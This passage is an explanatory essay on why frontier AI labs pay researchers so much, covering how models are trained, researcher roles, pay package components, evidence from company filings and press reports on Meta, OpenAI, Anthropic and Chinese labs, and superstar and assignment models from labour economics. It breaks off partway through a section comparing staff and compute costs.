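# Why frontier AI labs pay researchers so much: hiring, pay and the freedom to publish

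## What is a frontier AI researcher, and what is their pay made of?

A frontier AI researcher is a scientist or engineer who helps build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most work for a small group of companies called frontier labs. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since about 2013, competition between these companies for the same people has pushed pay far above what universities, governments and most other technology firms can offer. Much of that pay is equity, meaning ownership in the company.

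### How a lab builds a model

Pre-training is the first of two stages in building a large language model. In this stage, a model with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The lab pays for this before it has anything to sell. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost more than $100 million.

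Post-training turns the raw model into something people can use. Staff train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then have it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). This stage has become more complex. GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, went through separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, acting as an agent and general behaviour, according to Interconnects, the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

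A lab does only a few big pre-training runs a year, and an improvement that misses one has to wait for the next, but post-training can incorporate improvements almost continuously, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*.

Labs run experiments before and between the big runs. Most of what they spend on compute (the chips and computing time that AI work needs) goes to these experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The leading labs keep the details private, but Lambert has described a mid-sized case from the inside. Tülu 3 was a post-training project that the non-profit institute Ai2 ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024. The team had more than 20 authors and evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, or saved versions of a model. They tried ideas on small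 models first, where a failed experiment used less compute, and then tested the ones that worked on larger models. Around 80% of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and finished in under a day. About 19% used a 70-billion-parameter model and took two or three days, and only a handful used the largest model, with 405 billion.

### Scientists, engineers and infrastructure

The US Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) describes the software side of AI work as curating data, designing model architectures, writing the algorithms that train and adapt models, and deploying the result. Labs divide this work among three overlapping kinds of job.

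Research scientists come up with ideas, such as a new way of mixing training data or a change to the reward in reinforcement learning, and design experiments to test them. Research engineers make those ideas run on real hardware, and often have ideas of their own. The sample projects in Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pre-training* include comparing the efficiency of variants of the Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) and scaling a training job to thousands of chips. Infrastructure engineers build and maintain the systems everyone else depends on. For example, Anthropic has sought people to work on performance optimisation, distributed systems and large data pipelines.

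The distinctions between these roles matter less during a large training run. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* describes a job on the team that trains the company's production models. The duties range from experimental design to hardware debugging, including faults during a launch that "can't wait for tomorrow". Another Anthropic posting, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training*, uses both titles for one job. Press accounts of "researcher" pay also rarely separate the roles, so a figure reported for a star researcher may be the pay of someone whose main skill is keeping ten thousand chips in use.

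### Why the pool is small and slow to grow

Much of what these researchers know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and can hardly write down. An example is the judgement that a training run that seems to be failing halfway through will recover if left alone. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, depends on such knowledge more than most of computer science does. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) attributes this partly to researchers' limited understanding of why deep learning works, which means that little of the craft has made it into textbooks and it spreads through people with doctorates or years of applied practice.

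To get this practice, a person needs access to the machines. Companies and universities already had unequal access before the current boom. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, a single game-playing system from DeepMind, cost $35 million, at a time when the world's largest university robotics lab had an annual budget of $90 million. There is now a gap between companies as well. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

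Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. But people who work on small clusters don't learn to manage a very large training run. Even a leading lab does only a few such runs a year, so a newcomer gets few chances to watch one go wrong. Post-training is easier to learn elsewhere. Tülu 3, for example, used between 100 and 600 chips at a time. Experienced researchers are therefore probably scarcest in large-scale pre-training.

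Vipra and Korinek describe the supply of frontier engineers and researchers as price-inelastic in the short term, meaning that higher pay hardly increases their number. This is because the expertise takes years to acquire. Suppose that 300 people have run a large training job and every lab doubles its offer. Next month there are still 300 such people, but some have changed employers and all of them cost more. A new lab is in the worst position because it must hire from the leading labs for some roles, and few people will move to a company that is behind without a large raise.

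The supply of researchers does grow over time. Vipra and Korinek report that model developers were already hiring engineers with no AI background and training them in-house. But these engineers still learn inside the companies that have the compute.

### How many people there are

The answer depends on where one draws the line, and the estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers as of March 2026. It defined them as people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems. Its researchers built a classifier to recognise such jobs in postings and estimated the workforce from a large set of employee profiles. The definition excludes people who only use AI tools at work, but it includes many engineers who adapt existing models for banks or retailers and have never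 trained a frontier model.

A narrower measure counts authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports that the 2025 meeting accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors. It treats these authors as the field's elite and analyses a sample of more than 10,000 of them. As a count of frontier researchers, the measure wrongly includes doctoral students who have never worked on a large training run and misses lab employees whose work stays secret.

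There is no census of the people who can build a frontier model at scale. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, a Euronews article (Mealha, 2026), puts their number at "perhaps only a few hundred". Reuters' *AI Giants Throw Millions at Rare 10,000x AI Talent* (2025) gave a range from a dozen to one thousand for the most gifted engineers. These are journalists' estimates, and nobody has published a list of names or a method behind them. The low end presumably covers people whose ideas change what a model can do, and the high end covers people a lab would trust with a serious part of a training run.

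Lambert observes that the core modelling teams at successful labs stay small even as the companies grow. The labs do not publish the size of these teams, but as a rough check, if we assume ten labs with core teams of 30 to 100 people each, the total is 300 to 1,000. A few hundred to a thousand is a reasonable working figure, but it is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

### What a pay package contains

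An offer usually starts with a salary. Anthropic's London advertisement for a pre-training engineer listed a salary of £250,000 to £270,000, plus equity and possibly incentive pay. A signing bonus is a one-off payment for joining, often meant to replace money the recruit gives up by leaving their old employer. An annual bonus depends on how the person or the company has done that year.

The next part of pay is equity, which may be restricted stock units (RSUs) or stock options. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once set conditions are met, and a stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. Both normally vest, meaning they become the employee's own, over several years.

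Later top-up grants can exceed the original offer, especially when a rival is trying to recruit the researcher. Fortune (2025), citing a Reuters report, said OpenAI offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and equity increases of $20 million or more to staff who might have left for Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Those figures come from unnamed people, and no filing confirms them. Headline pay figures are also easy to misread, because they may refer to one year's salary and bonus or to a grant that vests over several years and whose value depends on the share price.

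Two ideas from labour economics help explain the size of an offer. A researcher's outside option is the best alternative available if she leaves. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, took his when he moved to start his own company in late 2025. The option has limits even for someone that famous because, as Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) points out, a frontier start-up needs huge amounts of compute and investors who will tolerate long losses. A compensating differential is extra pay that makes up for a worse feature of a job, or lower pay that someone accepts in return for a better one. A researcher accepts the second kind when she takes a smaller offer from a lab that allows her to publish.

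### Pay before 2025

The market for AI researchers took off after a team of three from the University of Toronto, including Sutskever, won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012 with a deep-learning model trained on graphics chips. Few people had expected the method to do so well, and most of those who understood it were academics. Google hired the three in 2013, Facebook recruited LeCun from New York University the same year, and in 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then a young London company. Professors kept moving into industry through the decade, and the first reports of pay packages in the millions appeared during that time.

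Hard figures were rare because companies do not have to disclose the pay of researchers who are not senior executives. OpenAI was an exception because it started at the end of 2015 as a non-profit, and American non-profits must report the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff to the tax authorities. Its filings, publicly available at ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, give the following pay, excluding benefits, for three of its early researchers.

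| Year | Ilya Sutskever | John Schulman | Diederik Kingma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,900,000 | $275,000 | $172,917 |
| 2017 | $748,908 | $718,728 | $545,833 |
| 2018 | $175,000 | $541,667 | $385,128 |
| 2019 | $263,441 | $466,932 | not listed |

The 2019 figures add together pay from the non-profit and from related organisations.

Sutskever's pay in 2016 was more than a quarter of all the wages OpenAI reported that year, when it employed 52 people. Ian Goodfellow, another recruit from Google, received $808,243 although he arrived only in March. According to a New York Times article carried by The Independent in April 2018, both sums include signing bonuses, which probably account for much of the later drop in Sutskever's pay. The table is therefore not evidence that researcher pay was falling.

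OpenAI, then a non-profit, could not offer the stock options that large technology companies handed out freely, and its staff knew what they were giving up. "I turned down offers for multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI," Sutskever told the newspaper. OpenAI instead offered a mission and a promise to share much of its work. That attracted some very sought-after people but did not always keep them. Goodfellow was back at Google after 11 months.

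The same article reports that specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock at the big technology companies, according to people who worked there or had received offers. Element AI, a Canadian lab, estimated that 22,000 people in the world were capable of serious AI research, about double its estimate of a year before. Pay rose even though this wide pool was growing quickly.

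OpenAI's filings are less informative about researchers' pay from 2019. OpenAI says it concluded in late 2017 that it needed a for-profit arm, and once that arm existed, the researchers' pay moved there. By 2023, the filings no longer listed the other researchers, but still listed Sutskever because he sat on the board, with $300,000 from related organisations. That figure is a poor guide to his total earnings, since it would not normally include the rising value of a stake he had not yet cashed in.

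Recruiting and pay escalated after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A dozen people involved in hiring AI researchers told Reuters that recruiting had since reached the level of professional sport. In early 2024, Efrati wrote in *The Talent Battle Behind Musk's Feud With OpenAI* that the experts in large-scale models would barely fill the bleachers of a high-school gym and commanded millions of dollars a year. Equity had also become much more valuable. OpenAI, which had no shares to offer in 2016, was worth $157 billion in October 2024, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

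## How much are researchers at frontier labs paid?

The average employee of Anthropic or OpenAI costs the company more than $1 million a year, mostly in stock. A small number of researchers have received offers worth tens of millions of dollars a year, mainly from Meta. The averages come from the companies' own financial data and are fairly reliable. Most of the largest figures come from unnamed sources, and Meta disputes several of these figures.

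### How good the evidence is

Securities filings are the best evidence of pay, because a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish its accounts, and its directors can be sued or prosecuted if the accounts are false. But filings contain totals for the whole workforce, not the pay of individual researchers.

Posted salaries and visa records are also reliable, but they exclude equity, which is most of what a frontier researcher earns. The figure in Anthropic's London advertisement, for example, was the salary alone. Some US states, including California, require employers to put a salary range in job advertisements. An employer that hires a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa must tell the US Department of Labor what wage it will pay, and the department publishes that wage.

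Websites such as Levels.fyi collect figures for total pay, including equity, that employees voluntarily report. These employees may not be typical, and those at private companies have to estimate the value of shares that aren't publicly traded.

Leaked figures are harder to judge, because a genuine document can still contain only a forecast. Rumoured offers are the weakest evidence, because they often reach the press through someone with an interest in the story. A rival's chief executive may want his staff to look loyal, a recruiter's fee usually rises with the salary, and a new recruit may not want people to think he moved for the money.

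### Anthropic's pay bill

No frontier lab that was a standalone company had published full accounts until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange. An amendment a week later added results for July to September. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that these quarterly accounts are unaudited.

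Anthropic's employee compensation came to $1.7 billion in the quarter, according to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported from the original filing. The average follows from those two numbers:

$1.7 billion ÷ 5,300 people ÷ 3 months ≈ $107,000 per person per month

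That is about $1.28 million a year. Even so, pay was only about a tenth of Anthropic's operating expenses for the quarter, which were $17.5 billion according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

The $107,000 is an average for everyone on the payroll, including lawyers, recruiters and office staff. Rijo reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, so much of its staff must work in sales and support. Researchers probably earn more than the company average.

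A few very large pay packages can also raise the mean. If 100 people at Anthropic each cost the company $20 million a year, they would account for $2 billion of an annual bill of $6.8 billion, and the other 5,200 employees would cost an average of about $920,000 each. The filing's totals fit both this case and one in which everyone earns roughly the same.

The headcount causes an error in the other direction, because Anthropic is growing fast and had fewer people to pay in July than at the end of September. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a count by People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles, showing that the number of researchers at Anthropic grew by about 150% in the year to August 2026. If the whole company grew at the same pace, its average headcount over the quarter was nearer 4,750, and the monthly cost per person was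 about $119,000.

### How stock-based compensation enters the accounts

Stock-based compensation is the accounting cost of equity given to staff. It differs from what the staff receive, and the difference can be very large at a company whose value is rising quickly.

Suppose an engineer receives 10,000 RSUs, vesting evenly over four years, when each share is worth $100. The company values the grant at $1 million and records an expense of $250,000 a year. Accounting rules fix the value on the day of the grant, so this expense stays the same when the share price changes. If the price rises to $500 soon after the grant and stays there, the engineer receives shares worth $1.25 million each year. If it falls to $20 instead, she receives shares worth $50,000 a year.

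Private companies often add a second condition to their RSUs, such as a stock-market listing, partly because employees could otherwise owe tax on shares they can't sell. Under US accounting rules, the company records no expense for these RSUs until the listing happens, then records a large catch-up charge for the time employees have already served. A private lab's reported pay bill can therefore look small for years while staff build up valuable claims to shares.

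Anthropic recorded $1.07 billion of stock-based compensation in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). If the $1.7 billion pay bill includes all of this, as one would expect, stock made up 63% of it. The remaining $630 million or so, annualized, is about $475,000 per employee, which would cover salary, cash bonuses and benefits. This is consistent with the London advertisement, since a salary of £260,000 is well over $300,000 before any bonus or benefits.

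The filing also shows that, at the end of September, Anthropic had yet to record $32.3 billion of expense for RSUs it had already granted, or about $6.1 million per employee, EconoTimes reported. At the third quarter's pace, recording it all would take seven and a half years, but RSUs at technology companies commonly vest over about four. The quarterly expense will therefore almost certainly rise, unless many people leave before their shares vest.

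Spread evenly over four years, the $32.3 billion comes to about $1.5 million per employee per year, or nearly $2 million with the $475,000 of other costs. This estimate is rough, since some grants have less than four years to run and some staff will leave, but it suggests that $1.28 million understates what Anthropic has promised its employees. Neither number includes any increase in the value of the shares since Anthropic granted them.

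Anthropic also recorded about $2 billion in the quarter for matching employees' donations to charity, which was more than its whole pay bill. The company reports this charge separately from stock-based compensation, and the money goes to charities rather than staff. The match may still be a reason to work there for an employee who already planned to give away much of her wealth.

### OpenAI's $1.5 million average

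OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so the best figure for its staff pay comes from a leak. Berber Jin and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a workforce of roughly 4,000. According to the data notes included in Low's (2026) repost of the article, the OpenAI figures come from a projection for 2025 that the company had shown investors that summer, so the final total may have been different.

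The $1.5 million is for stock alone. If OpenAI's salaries, bonuses and benefits cost about as much per person as Anthropic's, its average package was close to $2 million. Chief executive Sam Altman is far below that average, with no equity and a salary of about $76,000, according to Fortune (2026).

The Journal compared stock pay at OpenAI with stock pay at 18 other large technology companies shortly before they went public, using data from Equilar, a firm that collects pay disclosures. OpenAI's average per employee was about 34 times theirs, which implies that the others averaged roughly $44,000.

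Accounts of the Journal's comparison with Google differ. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's stock pay was seven times what Google reported in 2003, after adjusting for inflation. NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, a post from an American organisation that studies employee ownership, gives more than seven times before adjusting for inflation and about 4.5 times after. US consumer prices rose by roughly three-quarters between 2003 and 2025, so NCEO's two ratios are consistent. Both accounts put OpenAI's stock pay far above that of Google, which is famous for making its early staff rich.

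OpenAI's stock pay was also very large relative to its revenue, at 46.2%. The share before listing was 32.6% at Palantir, 14.6% at Google and 5.9% at Facebook, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, and the average for the 18 companies was about 6%. Anthropic was close to that average in the third quarter of 2026, with stock pay of $1.07 billion on revenue of $17 billion. Its staff were still very expensive by the standards of those 18 companies, but its revenue had grown twelvefold in a year.

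### Meta's offers in 2025

The best-known pay figures come from Meta's recruiting in the summer of 2025. The company's Llama 4 model had received a lukewarm response that spring, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was hiring for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) repeated an early rumour from Deedy Das, a venture capitalist outside the negotiations, who wrote on LinkedIn that Zuckerberg was personally negotiating packages of more than $10 million a year in liquid pay.

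Later that June, Altman said that Meta was trying to recruit OpenAI's staff with packages worth more than $100 million. Three researchers who ran OpenAI's Zurich office then left for Meta. Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta* (2025) reported that one of them, Lucas Beyer, called the idea that they were getting $100 million each "fake news". His denial is good evidence about those three people, but it doesn't show what Meta offered the others it approached.

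According to 宁, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said Meta's offers were real and were cheap compared with the value such researchers create. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay.

In July, Wired published a more detailed account, citing several people with direct knowledge of the deals. It reported that Meta had offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. According to The Decoder's (2025) summary of the report, at least ten of these offers went to OpenAI employees, mainly for leadership roles, and included stock that vested immediately. Stone called such statements false and said that others had "misrepresented" Meta's packages "all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education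 company DeepLearning.AI.

Some of the disagreement may be over the term "signing bonus". A package with $100 million of stock in its first year is not a signing bonus, but people might well call it one informally. Meta could then truthfully deny the bonus without denying the sum. That would not explain why Stone also rejected the account of the $300 million packages.

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a later DeepLearning.AI article, notes that Meta's offers also included compensation for equity that recruits forfeited by leaving their old employers. If a researcher gave up $60 million of unvested OpenAI stock to accept $300 million from Meta, she would gain $240 million from the move.

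The researcher Matt Deitke's deal was worth $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that figure.

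| Recipient | Reported size | Average per year | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Signing bonuses of $100 million | One-off | Rumour; denied by Meta, and by Beyer for three recruits |
| At least ten OpenAI staff | Up to $300 million over four years | Up to $75 million | Unnamed sources; denied by Meta |
| Matt Deitke | $250 million over four years | $62.5 million | Press report |
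| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Up to $250 million | Press report; disputed by Meta; offer refused |

The $1.5 billion was a maximum that assumed top bonuses and that Meta's shares would perform extremely well. Tulloch turned it down. He joined Meta some months later for an undisclosed sum, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's reporting. Kabir, writing in November, mentions a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left after a year. This is almost certainly Tulloch, but there is no good evidence that he ever had such a contract.

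Meta probably offered a few people more than $100 million each over several years. Several news organisations reported such packages from different sources, and executives at two rival labs said publicly that the offers were real. However, those executives were competing with Meta for the same staff, and the exact sums remain unconfirmed. OpenAI began to raise its own pay after losing people to Meta.

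### Google DeepMind

Pay at Google DeepMind is harder to establish because its parent company, Alphabet, combines DeepMind researchers' stock-based compensation with that of the rest of the group in its securities filings.

Meta recruited from DeepMind the same summer, and Jack Rae, a principal researcher there, was among those expected to move, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, responded to the bidding by saying that some things matter more than money. His remark suggests that DeepMind did not try to match the highest offers, though it may have in particular cases.

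Most of Alphabet's senior researchers could get an offer from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their packages are probably in the same broad range of one to a few million dollars a year. Alphabet may be able to keep them with a smaller package, because its shares are publicly traded and employees can normally sell them soon after they vest.

### Chinese labs

The figures for China come mostly from recruiters and anonymous staff. The fullest account is by the news outlet 36Kr, which 华尔街见闻 republished as *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. It divides the market into five tiers. The dollar amounts below use a rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

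| Tier | Annual package | In dollars | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading figures | 100 million yuan or more | $14 million or more | A few per company |
| Well-known senior staff | Over 10 million yuan | Over $1.4 million | 10 to 20 per large company |
| Most sought-after new graduates | 5 million yuan or more | $700,000 or more | Dozens per company |
| Ordinary researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan | $280,000 to $420,000 | The largest group |
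| Doctoral interns | 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day | $700 to $830 a day | Not given |

Pay has risen quickly even for ordinary researchers and interns. A researcher at a large company told 36Kr that an ordinary colleague would now expect at least 2 million yuan a year, compared with 1 million the year before. Two years ago, doctoral interns earned an average of 10,000 yuan a month. The best-paid interns now earn that much in two days.

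A more recent article, ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), reports higher pay in the upper tiers. According to the article, specialists in pre-training, post-training and infrastructure with three to five years of experience routinely get 10 million yuan or more at ByteDance's Seed team, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. Recruiters say a company now has to offer at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) to hire away a senior DeepSeek researcher. The article traces the increase to late 2025, when a large technology company offered triple pay to engineers at leading start-ups and forced those start-ups to respond.

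The word "routinely" is hard to reconcile with 36Kr's figure of 10 to 20 people per company. Pay may have risen between the two reports. The difference may also arise because recruiters deal mainly with people whom several companies want, and see less of the colleagues who stay put on ordinary pay. The estimate of 2 to 3 million yuan for the largest group is therefore a better guide to a typical Chinese researcher's pay. It is about a quarter to a third of Anthropic's average for all its staff.

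### From a new PhD to a star

There are more reported figures for new PhDs in China than in the United States. A recruiter quoted by 宁 said new PhDs from leading universities are paid 2 to 3 million yuan if they are ordinary candidates, 5 to 6 million if companies particularly want them, and 8 to 9 million (up to about $1.25 million) if they are the very best. 宁 warns that the companies have not confirmed these figures, some of which also circulated on social media. A doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance told 36Kr that his package of 6 million yuan consisted of cash, a bonus, ByteDance stock options and a separate class of shares tied to its chatbot, Doubao. A large part of the package depends on how ByteDance values its own equity.

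The available figures suggest that most new PhDs at American frontier labs are paid an estimated $400,000 to $1 million a year in total. Judging by Anthropic's advertisement, the salary alone is likely to exceed $300,000. Total pay is probably below the company-wide average because new staff have had no top-up grants. People with offers from several labs will be paid more than this estimate.

An established researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic probably earns between $1 million and $2 million a year, counting shares at their value when granted. The company averages fall in or near this range. Researchers are likely to earn more than the average employee, but a few huge packages raise the researchers' mean above what the typical researcher earns. Someone who joined early may have received far more, because the shares have since multiplied in value.

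Above this group, the evidence gets weaker as the sums get larger. OpenAI reportedly offered retention grants of $20 million or more, which would be worth about $5 million a year over four years. In China, the few leading figures at each company get at least $14 million a year, according to 36Kr. Meta's largest reported packages, excluding the one Tulloch refused, are worth between $60 million and $75 million a year. One such package would cover the average pay of nearly 60 Anthropic employees.

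## Why is one researcher worth so much to a lab?

A frontier lab spends billions of dollars on compute, and a few researchers' decisions determine how much it gets for that money. If one of them makes the compute even slightly more productive, the gain can exceed a pay package of tens of millions of dollars. Rival labs could make the same gain by hiring her, so they bid up her pay. Her pay is probably higher still because she knows about her employer's experiments, her employer fears helping a competitor, and she might start her own company. Nobody outside the labs has measured what an individual researcher contributes, so the evidence for these explanations is indirect.

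### A good decision is worth more when it applies to more compute

In a 1981 article on the economics of superstars, the economist Sherwin Rosen proposed two reasons why a few people in some professions earn far more than others who are almost as good. Customers do not treat several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and technology lets one performer serve an enormous audience at little extra cost. Acemoglu (2015), in *Superstars and Top Inequality*, a lecture at MIT, gives the example of music, where better technology means the top one or two performers can make all the recordings and capture a large share of the market.

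Improvements in training work similarly. Suppose a researcher finds a better way to mix training data. Finding it takes her about the same effort whether the lab uses it on 1,000 chips or 100,000, but the benefit is a hundred times as large with 100,000.

Suppose a researcher's work saves a lab 1% of its compute every year. That work is worth $10 million a year to a lab that spends $1 billion a year on compute, and $200 million to one that spends $20 billion. In practice the lab would probably spend the same amount and train a better model, but the saving is a convenient measure of what her work is worth.

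Her pay could still be far below $200 million. If these two labs are the only bidders, the smaller one drops out at $10 million, and the larger one can hire her for slightly more. If a third lab, which spends $15 billion, also wants her, it would pay up to $150 million, so the largest lab has to offer slightly more than that. Her skill and her value to the largest lab haven't changed, but her pay has risen fifteenfold because the second-highest bidder sets the price. In the same way, Meta's bidding in 2025 could raise pay at OpenAI without any change in what OpenAI's researchers produced.

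### Why small differences in skill lead to large differences in pay

That example assumes the labs have nobody else to hire. In reality, a lab that loses one researcher can hire the next best, so it will pay extra only for the difference between them. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), worked out what this means for chief executives. They used an assignment model, which matches people of different talent with firms of different size. Each firm hires one manager and chooses whoever adds the most value after subtracting the manager's pay. When no firm wants to switch managers, the following equation holds:

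w'(n) = C · S(n)^γ · T'(n)

- n is a rank. Firm 1 is the largest firm, and manager 1 is the most talented manager.
- w(n) is the pay of manager n, and w'(n) is the change in pay from one rank to the next.
- S(n) is the size of firm n, measured by its earnings or its market value.
- T(n) is the talent of manager n, and T'(n) is the change in talent from one rank to the next.
- C is the strength of talent's effect on earnings.
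- γ (gamma) describes how that effect grows with the size of the firm. If γ is 1, a manager adds the same percentage to a large firm as to a small one. If it is less than 1, large firms are harder to improve.

Talent and pay both fall as you move down the ranking, so w'(n) and T'(n) are negative. The left side is the money a firm saves by hiring someone one rank lower, and the right side is the value it loses. The best managers end up at the largest firms because a large firm gains more from a given difference in talent and can outbid a small one.

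Adding up these steps from the bottom of the ranking gives each person's pay. The table does this for three imaginary labs that each need one lead researcher. It sets C and γ to 1, measures each lab's size by its compute spending, and assumes that the lowest-ranked researcher could earn $1 million elsewhere.

| Lab's compute spending | Share of compute its researcher saves | Researcher's pay |
|---|---|---|
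| $20 billion | 1.0% | $12 million |
| $10 billion | 0.9% | $2 million |
| $1 billion | 0.8% | $1 million |

The smallest lab would save another $1 million a year if it had the middle researcher instead of its own, so she must earn $2 million or that lab would hire her away. The middle lab would save another $10 million if it had the best researcher, so the best researcher earns $12 million. The percentage of compute she saves is only a quarter higher than the lowest-ranked researcher's, but she earns 12 times as much. If the middle lab doubled its compute spending, her pay would rise to $22 million, even if nothing changed at her own lab.

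Gabaix and Landier fitted their model to data on large American companies and estimated that if the company with the 250th-best chief executive hired the best one instead, its value would rise by only 0.016%. Yet the best chief executive earned over 500% more than the 250th. At a company worth $500 billion, 0.016% is $80 million. A very large difference in pay is therefore poor evidence of a very large difference in ability. A lab can pay one person several times as much as another without believing press stories about "10,000x" engineers.

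Pay in this model also depends on the size of the other firms in the market. With Gabaix and Landier's preferred numbers, a firm that grows eightfold on its own pays its chief executive about twice as much, but if all large firms grow eightfold, pay rises eightfold everywhere. They found that the growth of large firms could explain the whole sixfold rise in American chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003, because the market value of those firms also rose sixfold.

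AI labs have been growing much faster than that. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $4.5 billion a quarter (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). In the third quarter, compute costs were 58% of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*), or about $9.9 billion on revenue of $17 billion. If other labs are growing at anything like this rate, the model implies a steep rise in pay even if researchers are no better than before.

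China offers a rough test of the model, which predicts that a researcher of given ability earns less in a country with smaller labs, as long as the two countries' job markets are separate. Typical pay in China is about a quarter to a third of Anthropic's average, but Anthropic has more than ten times the compute of MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The model therefore correctly predicts lower pay in China but overstates the difference, at least for those two companies. This may be because Chinese researchers can move to American labs, or because Chinese labs must at least match what other technology jobs pay.

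The model fits some research jobs better than others. A firm has one chief executive, but a lab has hundreds of researchers, and if five good ones could do the work of a star, nobody would pay the star more than those five cost together. Autor (2026), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, another MIT lecture, argues that employers often cannot combine many workers into one "super-worker", so wages need not be proportional to skill. This limit probably applies to the few people who decide how to set up a large training run, because the lab has to settle on one architecture and one mix of data, and two fairly good leaders can't replace an excellent one. It applies less to work that a manager can divide, such as cleaning data.

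A saving of 1% per researcher also cannot be typical. If each of 500 researchers independently saved 1% of the remaining compute over a year, the lab would end the year needing about 1/150 as much compute for the same result. Labs do not improve nearly that fast, so most researchers must save less than 1% or make improvements that overlap.

Finally, the value of an improvement depends on how long it lasts. In Gabaix and Landier's framework, if a firm discounts future money at 5% a year, a permanent increase in earnings is worth about 21 times as much as one that lasts a year. They found that a company's market value predicted its chief executive's pay better than its sales or earnings did, which suggests that a good chief executive's effects last. But research ideas go out of date quickly, and rivals often copy them within months. A lab's annual compute budget is therefore probably a better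 guide to a researcher's value than the company's market value, which gives much larger numbers. For example, Kabir mentions that Anthropic could list at a value of $1.5 trillion, and 0.016% of that is $240 million.

### What staff cost compared with compute

If scale explains high pay, pay should be small next to the compute that researchers control. Epoch AI published the first detailed estimates of the split between staff and compute costs in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which covers OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. The paper estimates staff costs by multiplying the number of contributors by the share of their time they probably spent on the model, the length of the project and an assumed pay package with a median of $330,000 a year. For hardware, it counts only the value the chips lost while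 the lab was using them for experiments and training.

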